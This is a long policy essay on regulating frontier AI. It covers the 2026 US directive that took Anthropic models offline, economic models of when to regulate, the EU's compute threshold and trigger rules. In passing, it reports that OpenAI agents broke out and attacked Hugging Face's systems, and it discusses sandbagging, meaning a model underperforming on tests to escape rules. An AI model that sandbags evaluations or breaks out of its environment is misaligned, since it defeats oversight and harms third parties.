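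If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. At the latest rate, the time horizon of AI agents will roughly double between the signing and the second deadline. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline would break a promise to the president without breaking the law. Companies may worry a great deal about breaking that promise now, but very little once the next administration takes office.

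### What the fast measures gave up

The fast American measures were mostly narrow. The June directive removed two models from one company, and if Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, anyone who wanted the same capability could still get it elsewhere. A law such as SB 53 covers every developer that meets its definition. Some observers suspected that the directive was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. A published rule that applied to all developers would have raised less suspicion.

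Acting quickly also left little room for objections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the release. Anthropic had no draft to comment on and no stated standard to meet. Even the EU's hurried amendment drew formal opinions from the European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the EU's data-protection authorities. Parliament adopted none of the 14 further changes that two political groups proposed in the final round, but the proposals are public.

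A government can also undo a fast measure quickly. If the June directive was a mistake, Anthropic's customers lost 18 days to it. The EU needed eight months to postpone duties that it had already decided were premature, even though it faced a deadline. An official who is unsure whether a new model is dangerous has good reason to prefer a measure that is easy to reverse. But being easy to reverse is a serious weakness in a duty that has to last for years, such as reporting on training runs, because an election can end it.

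The slower laws have lasted better so far. The EU has kept its duties on general-purpose models despite a determined campaign to cut regulation, and California's SB 53 has survived its first year. But the EU and New York each postponed a start date that legislators had already voted for, so companies can't rely on the date in a new law.

China's rules on generative AI show that a government can make binding rules quickly and still consult the public. The country's internet regulator published a draft in April 2023 and took public comments for a month. It then softened the draft considerably and had the rules in force by August 15, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. But the regulator didn't need a parliament's approval, and Chinese companies have much less chance of overturning such rules in court than American or European companies do.

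In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic suggested a different way to combine speed with accountability. It agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Congress would first have to pass such a law. Officials could then act within days under rules that Congress had already debated.

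## Should regulators act early or wait for evidence?

A legislature that passes a law on frontier AI in 2027 has to guess what developers will be building in 2029. Most people who have thought hard about when to pass such laws agree that governments know too little, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to wait.

### The case for waiting

Leicht argues that legislators can't write good detailed rules until they know how advanced AI will work, but doesn't claim that AI is safe. In mid-2025 the most likely form of advanced AI was an agent trained with reinforcement learning and run for a long time on a lot of inference compute. Such agents would probably master one line of work after another, starting with programming. People would lose jobs sector by sector, and retraining schemes would have to follow the same order. Developers would also want records of how people do their jobs,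 so lawmakers would have to decide who may sell those records. A different technique would change all of this. Leicht couldn't even say whether a law should regulate models, the systems that contain them or the companies.

Leicht doubts that officials can see the next change coming. Tracking chips doesn't help much, because the best ones suit almost any kind of AI work and their owners can split them among renters. Nobody could have predicted reasoning models from public data on who owned which cluster. Research papers are a poor guide too, since outsiders sometimes learn of an idea only once it is in a product. Effects on jobs and growth are much clearer evidence, but they come late, and a small gain in capability could suddenly make them much larger.

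A law based on a wrong guess could also be hard to repeal, and Leicht worries that it would use up political capital its supporters would need for a better one. Leicht still opposed the proposed moratorium on state laws, because governments might need to act at any time, and supported transparency rules, more expertise in government and work on society's defences. In March 2026, Leicht wrote in *Threading the Needle* that pausing AI was "bad policy and worse politics". That was before the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, so it is weak evidence of Leicht's view at the end of the year.

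Waiting for evidence helps only if the technology settles down. If developers change their methods again in 2028, a rule based on two more years of evidence will fit the technology as poorly as one written today. Leicht acknowledges this problem and asks for reliable criteria for distinguishing lasting paradigms from passing ones, but nobody has supplied them.

### The case for acting early

Frontier AI advances much faster than legislation, so a government that waits for proof before drafting a law will probably end up with one written for systems developers have long since surpassed. Some harms also cannot be undone, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights.

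Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments shouldn't expect a warning before they lose the ability to restrain AI. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict before training what a model will be able to do. Nobody can yet measure whether a model could set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous successor by itself. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do much of the research needed to build a directly harmful one, which implies that governments should act well before any model appears directly harmful.

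Not knowing when it will be too late to regulate doesn't mean that point is close, and the same argument would have supported acting in 2015. To argue that it is close, Barnett cites trends such as chip smuggling, published research on training across many small sites, and the race to automate AI research. These trends show well enough that regulation is getting harder, but not how soon it will be too late.

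Leicht and Barnett agree that no reliable early indicator exists. Leicht's main worry is entrenching a bad rule, and Barnett's is losing the chance to make a good one. Their first steps also differ less than their conclusions. Barnett would require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. New chips would have to report their location to work, and countries would get chipmaking equipment only if they seemed likely to accept later inspections. None of this would stop anyone from training a model, though it would burden companies that sell chips.

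### Preparing now and deciding later

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 Institute for Law & AI essay by Winter and Bullock, bases a strategy on this overlap. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

They reject leaving AI to the market because companies compete on speed and don't bear most of the harm they may cause, for example to national security. But they also reject strict precautionary rules, which could drive development abroad and delay AI's benefits. Precaution also gives little guidance on what to restrict, since it assumes that nobody understands the risks.

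Their own case depends most on the assumption that institutions take a long time to build. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* summary puts this at years, and concludes that society can't wait until the capabilities exist. The essay recommends:

- powers to demand information from developers, and protected channels for whistleblowers
- secure ways for allied governments to share what they learn
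- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute
- government capacity to test models before release
- voluntary security standards against the theft of model weights

Winter and Bullock say that these steps would barely burden companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This is plausible for hiring experts, but less so for mandatory testing, which can delay a release. They also write that, because a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution may be near, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds would be worth doing. Taken literally, that would also justify many restrictions. They avoid this conclusion partly by assuming that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, so a reader who doubts that assumption could accept the rest of the argument and still want a ban.

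In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives another reason to prepare. If AI causes serious disruption, an angry public may push politicians into badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. People who think catastrophe is unlikely could find this more persuasive than the direct risks, because it depends only on voters becoming angry.

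### The economics of waiting

Economists have a standard argument for delay. A company that can build a factory this year or next should want more than a small expected profit before it builds this year, because it can't get its money back if the market turns out poor. If it waits, it can still decide not to build.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this question to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that only waits can see how AI develops, but it builds no skills. A small pilot costs money and is worth it only if it leaves the company better able to act later. The argument for preparing to regulate is roughly the same. The paper also repeats an old caution that waiting preserves an option only if the right to act later is credible.

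Both sides of the AI debate can use this theory. If a law is hard to repeal, passing it is like building the factory, and legislators should wait. But the spread of a technology may be just as hard to undo, in which case allowing it is the irreversible step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same conflict in climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

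Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, a sector should switch to the new technology once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is what the sector gains today. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is how likely it is to strike in a given year if it is coming, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket adds the old technology's lost future output to the lasting net damage, where $\delta$ measures the damage, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and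 $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

In the paper's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster technology should spread more slowly in the long run because the damage grows with it. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's damage in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one. By the same equation, the safest sectors would start using the technology after about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one, so the extra caution applies mainly to dangerous uses.

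These decades should not be read as a timetable for AI, because the 60-year figure depends on a growth rate just below the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. They also assume that, in every sector, a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption. Their recommendation is easier to apply. If regulators can't tax each sector separately, they can keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, and allow it in the others. This restriction would start early and loosen with evidence, but it covers the use of AI and wouldn't stop developers from training stronger models.

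Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Joshua Gans drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays those discoveries, and faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse it. In separate work, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand.

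Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less hopeful about liability. A developer who sincerely believes that a model is harmless will expect no bill and release it, and limited liability caps what the developer would have to pay anyway. They find that a regulator should instead choose between full release and a limited test, then use the results to approve the model or withdraw it. If testing on $m$ people reveals the harm with probability $(m/\kappa)^a$, where $\kappa$ is the number that makes discovery certain and $a$ is less than one, the best size for the test is

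$$\frac{m}{\kappa}=\left(a\Lambda\,\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $N$ is the population and $\Lambda$ is the expected benefit of knowing the result, relative to the expected cost of exposing one more person now. With $a=\tfrac12$, halving $\Lambda$ cuts the test to a quarter of its size. Developers would test on too many people, because they ignore most of the harm to others and underestimate the rest.

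This policy requires the regulator to be able to withdraw the AI model after release. If release is irreversible, test results can't change the decision later, so the regulator should approve or forbid the model at once, depending on whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Anthropic could switch off two models on the day the government ordered it to, but a developer can't do that with open weights. The analysis also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which limits the harm from a small test. A small test gives much less protection against an agent that breaks out and attacks somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026.

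Regulators may also need to learn whether the remedy works. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to keep a year's lead from disappearing. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without protection. Even if a company uses all its compute for safety research, getting under the cap takes at least 17.2 months, and development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the work takes over 34 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The inputs are forecasters' judgements, and the regulator has to commit before anyone has measured how productive safety research is.

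### A worked example

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A rule made now has a 50% chance of preventing some harm, because legislators may aim it wrongly. In two years they will know more, and a rule made then would have a 90% chance. But there is a probability $q$ that the chance to act will have gone by then, because the harm has happened or has become unstoppable. Waiting is better if

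$$0.9(1-q) > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 44\%$$

| Chance that the opportunity goes | Rule now prevents the harm | Rule in two years prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 81% |
| 30% | 50% | 63% |
| 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

If $q$ is 60%, the government should act now, which gives it a 50% chance of success. If it could first lower $q$ to 30% by tracking chips, hiring inspectors and passing laws that grant the powers it might need, it should prepare and wait, which raises its chance to 63%. That 13-point gain justifies preparing if preparation costs less than 13% of what the harm would cost. Preparation easily meets that test for a catastrophe, but perhaps not for a wave of spam.

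Preparation doesn't always change the choice. If it lowers $q$ only from 90% to 70%, a later rule would still succeed just 27% of the time, and the government should act now. So people who think the opportunity is almost gone have a consistent reason to consider "prepare first" inadequate.

The 44% threshold also depends on how easily legislators can correct a bad rule. If they were certain to replace the early rule with the better one in two years, provided the opportunity remained, acting now would never be worse than waiting. If they had only a 50% chance of replacing it, waiting would be better only for $q$ below 29%. The burden of the rule raises the threshold. If two extra years under the rule were a tenth as bad as the harm itself, and nobody could improve the rule later, waiting would be better for $q$ up to about 56%.

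### How easily can governments correct a mistake?

Bad rules aren't always permanent. In 2025, the US government dropped President Biden's order on AI and a rule on exports of chips and model weights, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Governments can evidently undo AI rules faster than advocates of waiting suggest.

But they were repealing or delaying these rules, which is easier than improving them. Companies also don't get back what they spent preparing for a deadline that moved. Acting too late can be much worse, since no later government can take back a dangerous open-weight model. With most AI harms, though, regulators can still act later. They can order a company to fix a hiring tool that discriminates, although waiting for evidence harms the people the tool rejects in the meantime.

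### How much does waiting teach?

The example above assumes that legislators learn a great deal in two years. If the later rule had a 60% chance of working instead of 90%, waiting would be better only when $q$ is below 17%.

Waiting let California legislators draw on an expert report when they wrote SB 53. The EU gave its standards bodies years, but they still did not finish in time.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years without a disaster lower the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 18%, and ten years lower it to 13%. The example assumes that if the danger is real, disaster is equally likely at any time. For frontier AI the evidence is even weaker, because two safe years with today's models are little evidence that the models developers release in the third year will be safe.

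Regulators learn more from waiting if they use the time to collect evidence through reporting requirements and government testing. Without these, officials in 2028 may know more about AI in general but little about what happens inside AI companies.

### Would a warning come in time?

Many people who favor waiting expect a serious but limited accident to eventually show governments what to do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a small example, though governments already had a suitable treaty and a scheduled conference.

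Regulators may have very little time to act on a warning about AI. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months, and even SB 53, which was quick for a law, took a year. Unless regulators already have the powers they need, a law prompted by a warning about frontier models is likely to come after the capability has spread.

Governments responded unevenly to warnings in 2026. Two Anthropic models went offline because of a jailbreak that, by the company's account, exposed only minor flaws, while the hack of Hugging Face didn't count as a reportable incident under SB 53. Neither incident had led Congress to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December.

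The difference had more to do with existing legal powers than with how serious each incident was. The Commerce Department could use its export controls the same day, while California was bound by a narrow definition. Anthropic's dispute with the administration may also have contributed, so nobody knows how officials would have treated the same jailbreak at another company.

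## Can a rule keep up with the frontier without new legislation?

Legislators can write a law that changes without new legislation by letting an agency adjust it, tying it to a measurement that changes with the technology, or having parts of it start or end when a stated condition is met. Any of these is faster than passing a new law, which took a year for California's SB 53 and more than four years for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But somebody still has to decide, measure or report something, and each design tends to fail at that step.

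| Design | Who decides | How fast the rule can change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency changes the threshold | Officials, subject to a veto | Within months | Officials don't act |
| The threshold follows the largest model | Whoever trains that model | Within days | Developers time their disclosures to move it |
| The threshold follows the best open model | Whoever releases that model | Within days | One release frees every weaker model |
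| The threshold depends on a developer's revenue or spending | Legislators, once | Coverage changes yearly, with the accounts | It misses cheap or unprofitable developers |
| Periodic review | Officials, then often legislators | Every one to four years | The review changes nothing |
| Sunset clause | Legislators, by renewing the rule or not | On the expiry date | A deadlock ends a useful rule |
| Trigger rule | Whoever runs the test | Within weeks | The test is vague or easy to game |

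### Changing the number by delegated act

The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is the main trial of letting an executive body update a rule without new legislation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithmic improvements. It does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in an existing law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so the EU could rely less on compute without passing a new law.

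The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 97* is quick by EU standards. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by three more. The wait is shorter if both say early that they won't object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

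A threshold changed this way is already a little out of date when it takes effect. Suppose frontier training compute grows $r$-fold a year, the objection period lasts $d$ years and the Commission issues a new act every $T$ years. Between the decision on one threshold and the day the next one replaces it, compute grows by a factor of $r^{\,d+T}$. At the trend rate of $r = 5$, this gives:

| Time between acts | Three-month objection period | Six-month objection period |
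|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.3-fold | 5-fold |
| One year | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
| Four years | 930-fold | 1,400-fold |

So two acts a year would keep the threshold reasonably current. The number has stayed at $10^{25}$ because Article 51 sets no deadline and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary, not because of the procedure. Legislators can set a deadline when they want one. The EU's 2026 amendment gives the Commission until August 2, 2027 to adopt a different set of delegated acts, on overlaps between the high-risk duties and product-safety law.

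Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025, but the amendments to the AI Act it proposed that November left the threshold unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that this kept an "outdated compute threshold" in place, Euronews (2025) reported.

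LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities. The same note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could have made the law less dependent on compute. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. The official text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$. If frontier training compute kept to its trend, it had by then grown about 25-fold since the AI Act entered into force.

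### How a moving threshold might work

The Commission may have hesitated partly because there are good arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, sets them out. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. The reasons to raise it are that society may learn to cope with a capability, perhaps with the help of other AI, and that a regulator can test only so many models. The study recommends raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP, using it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year.

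The argument about capacity is the most convincing. The study's forecasts for the number of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP range from 25 to 2,007, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Epoch AI had listed 33 public models above the threshold a year earlier, so the unit had about one official for each model on that list.

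But a threshold of $10^{26}$ would probably not have covered GPT-5, which took about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by Epoch's speculative estimate. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate individual models that fall below it.

The study would have the regulator check at each review how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast training is becoming more efficient. As older capabilities became reachable with less compute, the regulator would use other rules for them and lower the threshold only as a last resort. It would also publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends. For a six-month review period, the study would set the threshold high enough to allow for a doubling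 of compute. That margin covers the time between reviews but not the objection period, so in the EU the threshold would need to allow for at least a 3.3-fold increase.

The study compares reviews on fixed dates with continuous assessment by a standing expert body. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but companies can also time their training runs and disclosures to suit the schedule. A standing body builds expertise and can respond to a breakthrough at once, but developers may face an assessment without warning. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the standing body. The EU already has one in its AI Office, so expertise alone evidently doesn't produce a decision.

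The study assumes that training compute grows faster than algorithmic efficiency, though it acknowledges that efficiency is hard to measure. That assumption looks weaker now, because several published estimates of the efficiency gain exceed compute's fivefold yearly growth. If these estimates are right, the regulator might have to lower the threshold and exempt models developed before a certain date, since the lower threshold would otherwise cover hundreds of old models.

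The study also found no sign that developers were getting large gains from improvements to the same base model that needed little compute. Such gains, it says, would invalidate compute-based governance entirely. OpenAI's reported use of one base model from o1 to GPT-5 is closer to that case than the study suggests, though it doesn't fully match because reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute.

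### Thresholds that follow other models

A formula can update the threshold without anyone having to decide on a new one. Under one version, the threshold is always a tenth of the largest known training run, which should keep the number of covered models roughly steady. If Grok 4 is the largest at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold is $5 \times 10^{25}$ and GPT-5 is just above it. If a company then announces a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$, the threshold rises to $5 \times 10^{26}$ and the rule no longer covers GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is no safer than before.

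A company could therefore relax the rule for its smaller models, and for its rivals, by disclosing a very large run at a convenient moment. Erben and colleagues warn about this and suggest tracking the trend across several frontier models instead of a single record-setting run. That would help, but the regulator would still need reliable figures from every leading developer.

The US tied an export threshold to open models in its January 2025 rule on chips and model weights, which the Commerce Department dropped that May. The rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations but exempted any less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for export controls, because a foreign buyer who can download a better model gains nothing from a weaker one.

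How long a closed model stays covered depends on how the regulator compares it with open ones. If the regulator compares capabilities, most closed models would stop being covered after about four months, the recent average lag of open models. If it compares training compute, a closed model may stay covered long after anyone can download an equally capable one, since Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute. An open model trained inefficiently could also end coverage for closed models that are much more capable. A foreign government opposed to the controls could weaken them by paying for the release of a large open model.

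The idea suits safety duties much less well. If somebody releases a dangerous open model, that is no reason to stop testing closed ones.

### Thresholds based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. The rules would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. By their count, only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

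They doubt that an agency could keep a compute threshold effective even if it updated the number regularly, because it would also have to keep redefining training compute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so the agency would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A company could also use a model covered by the rules to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below the threshold. American states might answer these questions differently, so a model could count as frontier AI in one state but not in another.

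A threshold based on a company's total spending can still work if training methods change, because it doesn't depend on how the company trains its models. It also lets the regulator address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee. A dollar threshold also adjusts a little as chips improve. At the current rate of improvement, the same budget buys about seven times as much compute after five years, so small companies don't come under the rule merely because chips have become cheaper.

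A spending threshold may miss a company like Moonshot, which can match a leading model with far less compute. The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York would miss a well-funded laboratory that trained a dangerous model before selling anything. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't easily avoid through their accounting.

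Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this as one way to regulate AI among others. It works best for duties on the companies that reach new capabilities first. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both its compute and its revenue thresholds. A law that applied to developers exceeding either threshold would be harder to escape but would cover many more companies.

### Reviews and expiry dates

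*Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the Act more widely by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that. It has kept to the yearly schedule so far (*The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, 2026). But neither review obliges officials to change anything, and the yearly one doesn't cover the compute threshold. At the trend rate, frontier compute grows 625-fold in the four years between the wider evaluations.

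A sunset clause forces a decision by ending a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This partly addresses Leicht's worry that a bad AI law would be hard to repeal, but it also gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lapsed before governments renewed it. MIRI's draft treaty would end emergency changes to its training limits after 30 days unless the US and China both agreed to keep them. If a new algorithm made the old limit unsafe and the two countries couldn't agree, the unsafe limit would return.

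The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's power to change the compute threshold. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal seems sensible for this power and for reporting duties, which impose little burden and would leave the regulator without information it needs if they lapsed. Expiry is easier to defend for a ban on training, because a mistaken ban does more harm the longer it lasts.

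### Trigger rules

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out rules for AI developers in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under these rules, if a model has a particular dangerous capability, its developer must have specific safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready.

For example, the dangerous capability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer would first run a cheap early-warning test, such as a set of laboratory questions, which a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous. A model that passes would then take a slower, more realistic test while the developer prepares filters that stop users from getting this help and security that stops thieves from copying the model. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on a forecast, because anyone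 who thinks the capability is decades away should expect the rule to require very little of developers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote rules of this kind for themselves, starting with Anthropic in 2023. A company that writes its own trigger, runs the test and judges the result can update the rule within days, but can also weaken it. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a model's capabilities. The third version, from February 2026, replaced that firm commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the world may end up less safe. In 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

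Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it also shows why outsiders can't rely much on voluntary triggers. The pledge to pause mattered most in a close race, which is also when a company has the most reason to drop it.

Transformer describes a disagreement over who should write these commitments. Some people would leave them to the companies, some want governments to require companies to write and keep commitments without dictating their content, and others want governments to write the commitments themselves. The essay supports the second position, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will ignore unenforced promises, but that governments don't yet know enough about dangerous capabilities to put particular triggers into law. California's SB 53 comes close to this approach by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can rewrite it if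 they publish the new version with their reasons.

### Are the tests good enough?

Leicht thinks trigger rules are elegant in theory but would work badly in practice. Companies can't plan around a trigger that depends on an expert panel's judgement, because it is too vague. A trigger that depends on a specific test is easy to game, either by training a model for the test or by sandbagging, which means making the model perform below its ability so that the rule doesn't apply.

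Later evidence mostly supports this objection. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon spanned three doublings, so a trigger set inside that range could easily take effect several months early or late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

A trigger can combine a specific threshold with judgement, as the AI Act does. Developers can argue that a model above the Act's compute threshold is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below it, including in response to a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission planned to rely on these alerts in the year before it gained its full powers, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Under this system, most companies know whether the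 rule applies to them, and the panel can look into cases where a company seems to be avoiding it.

Regulators can also make gaming harder. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They also mention a proposal to make developers predict their test results before the full training run. This is meant to test whether developers understand what they are building, but a model that did far worse than predicted would also raise suspicion of sandbagging. Neither check would catch a developer who lies consistently, so outside testers and whistleblowers would still matter.

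A third reply is to make the first consequence mild. If crossing a trigger leads only to more testing, a false alarm wastes a few weeks and developers have less reason to cheat. This works less well for the later triggers that could stop a release.

Leicht's other objection is that voters reward politicians for dealing with a problem they can see, while a trigger law does nothing at first and may never do anything. The EU's recent experience gives this some support, since Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's proposed trigger for the high-risk duties with fixed dates.

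On the other hand, legislators do pass rules that take effect years later. Illinois's audits and the last of the EU's high-risk duties don't start until 2028. Legislators seem willing to wait for a rule to take effect as long as they know the date. Supporters of trigger rules could put the parts that wait for a trigger in the same law as duties that start at once, so politicians could point to duties already in force. That comes close to what Leicht asks for, a conditional law that is also politically attractive.

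### Which measures have to come first?

A regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about, and it will struggle to justify blocking one it hasn't tested. So reporting has to come first, then testing, then any regular use of a power to block models.

The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose a first notice when the developer commits its chips, about three to four weeks before training, with more detail once training is complete and again when the model is final. Developers often plan the infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead, but at that stage they know too little about the model to file a useful report.

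A regulator can check the declared compute by comparing two estimates. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and how busy they were. The other uses the model's size:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters active at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of 6. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, so a tenfold difference would suggest a false report.

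Testing takes longer to organise. The Commission couldn't evaluate models until a year after the duties on their developers began. It also had to draft rules, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, on how an evaluation proceeds and how the Commission selects independent experts. Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators in September 2026. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of what Amodei wanted into law a year earlier.

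Nobody has proposed exactly the following sequence, but each step has supporters.

| Step | Condition for starting it | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers report large training runs, safety plans and serious incidents | None, because developers already have the information | Casper and colleagues; Erben and colleagues for training runs |
| 2. Officials and outside evaluators test the leading models | Reports show which models to test, and the testers have staff, access and a procedure | Amodei; the EU, which has made it law |
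| 3. Developers must write their own triggers and keep to them | Tests can give at least a rough warning of a dangerous capability | Transformer |
| 4. The government sets the triggers | Independent testers get similar results and can usually detect sandbagging | Some of the people Transformer describes, though without this condition |
| 5. The government blocks a release | A model crosses a trigger without adequate safeguards, and the developer can appeal | Anthropic, which asked for a fair process set out in law |

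Step 4 is the hardest to reach, because current tests don't meet its condition. A government may face an emergency before then, as the Commerce Department believed it did in June 2026. It would need a power to block a model on weaker evidence, with a short time limit and a quick appeal.

The five steps have to take effect in order, but legislators could pass them all in a single law, with the later ones taking effect only once their conditions hold. Transformer warns that if legislators wait for a model to cross a tripwire and then need another 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late. If they passed a separate law for each step, one after another, and each took that long, the last would pass ten years after they started on the first.

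Someone would then have to certify that each condition holds, and a developer that dislikes step 4 could argue indefinitely that the tests aren't ready. Legislators can limit this by setting a latest start date for each step, as the Commission did when it proposed to delay the high-risk duties. A company could still gain some time by stalling, but only until that date.

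## Can governments slow the frontier itself, and when would a slowdown be worth most?

Under rules on reporting and testing, a developer that complies can still build its next model as fast as it likes. In 2026, employees of the AI companies, and then some of their chief executives, began asking governments to control the speed of development as well. They call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping them.

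### The proposals of 2026

In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

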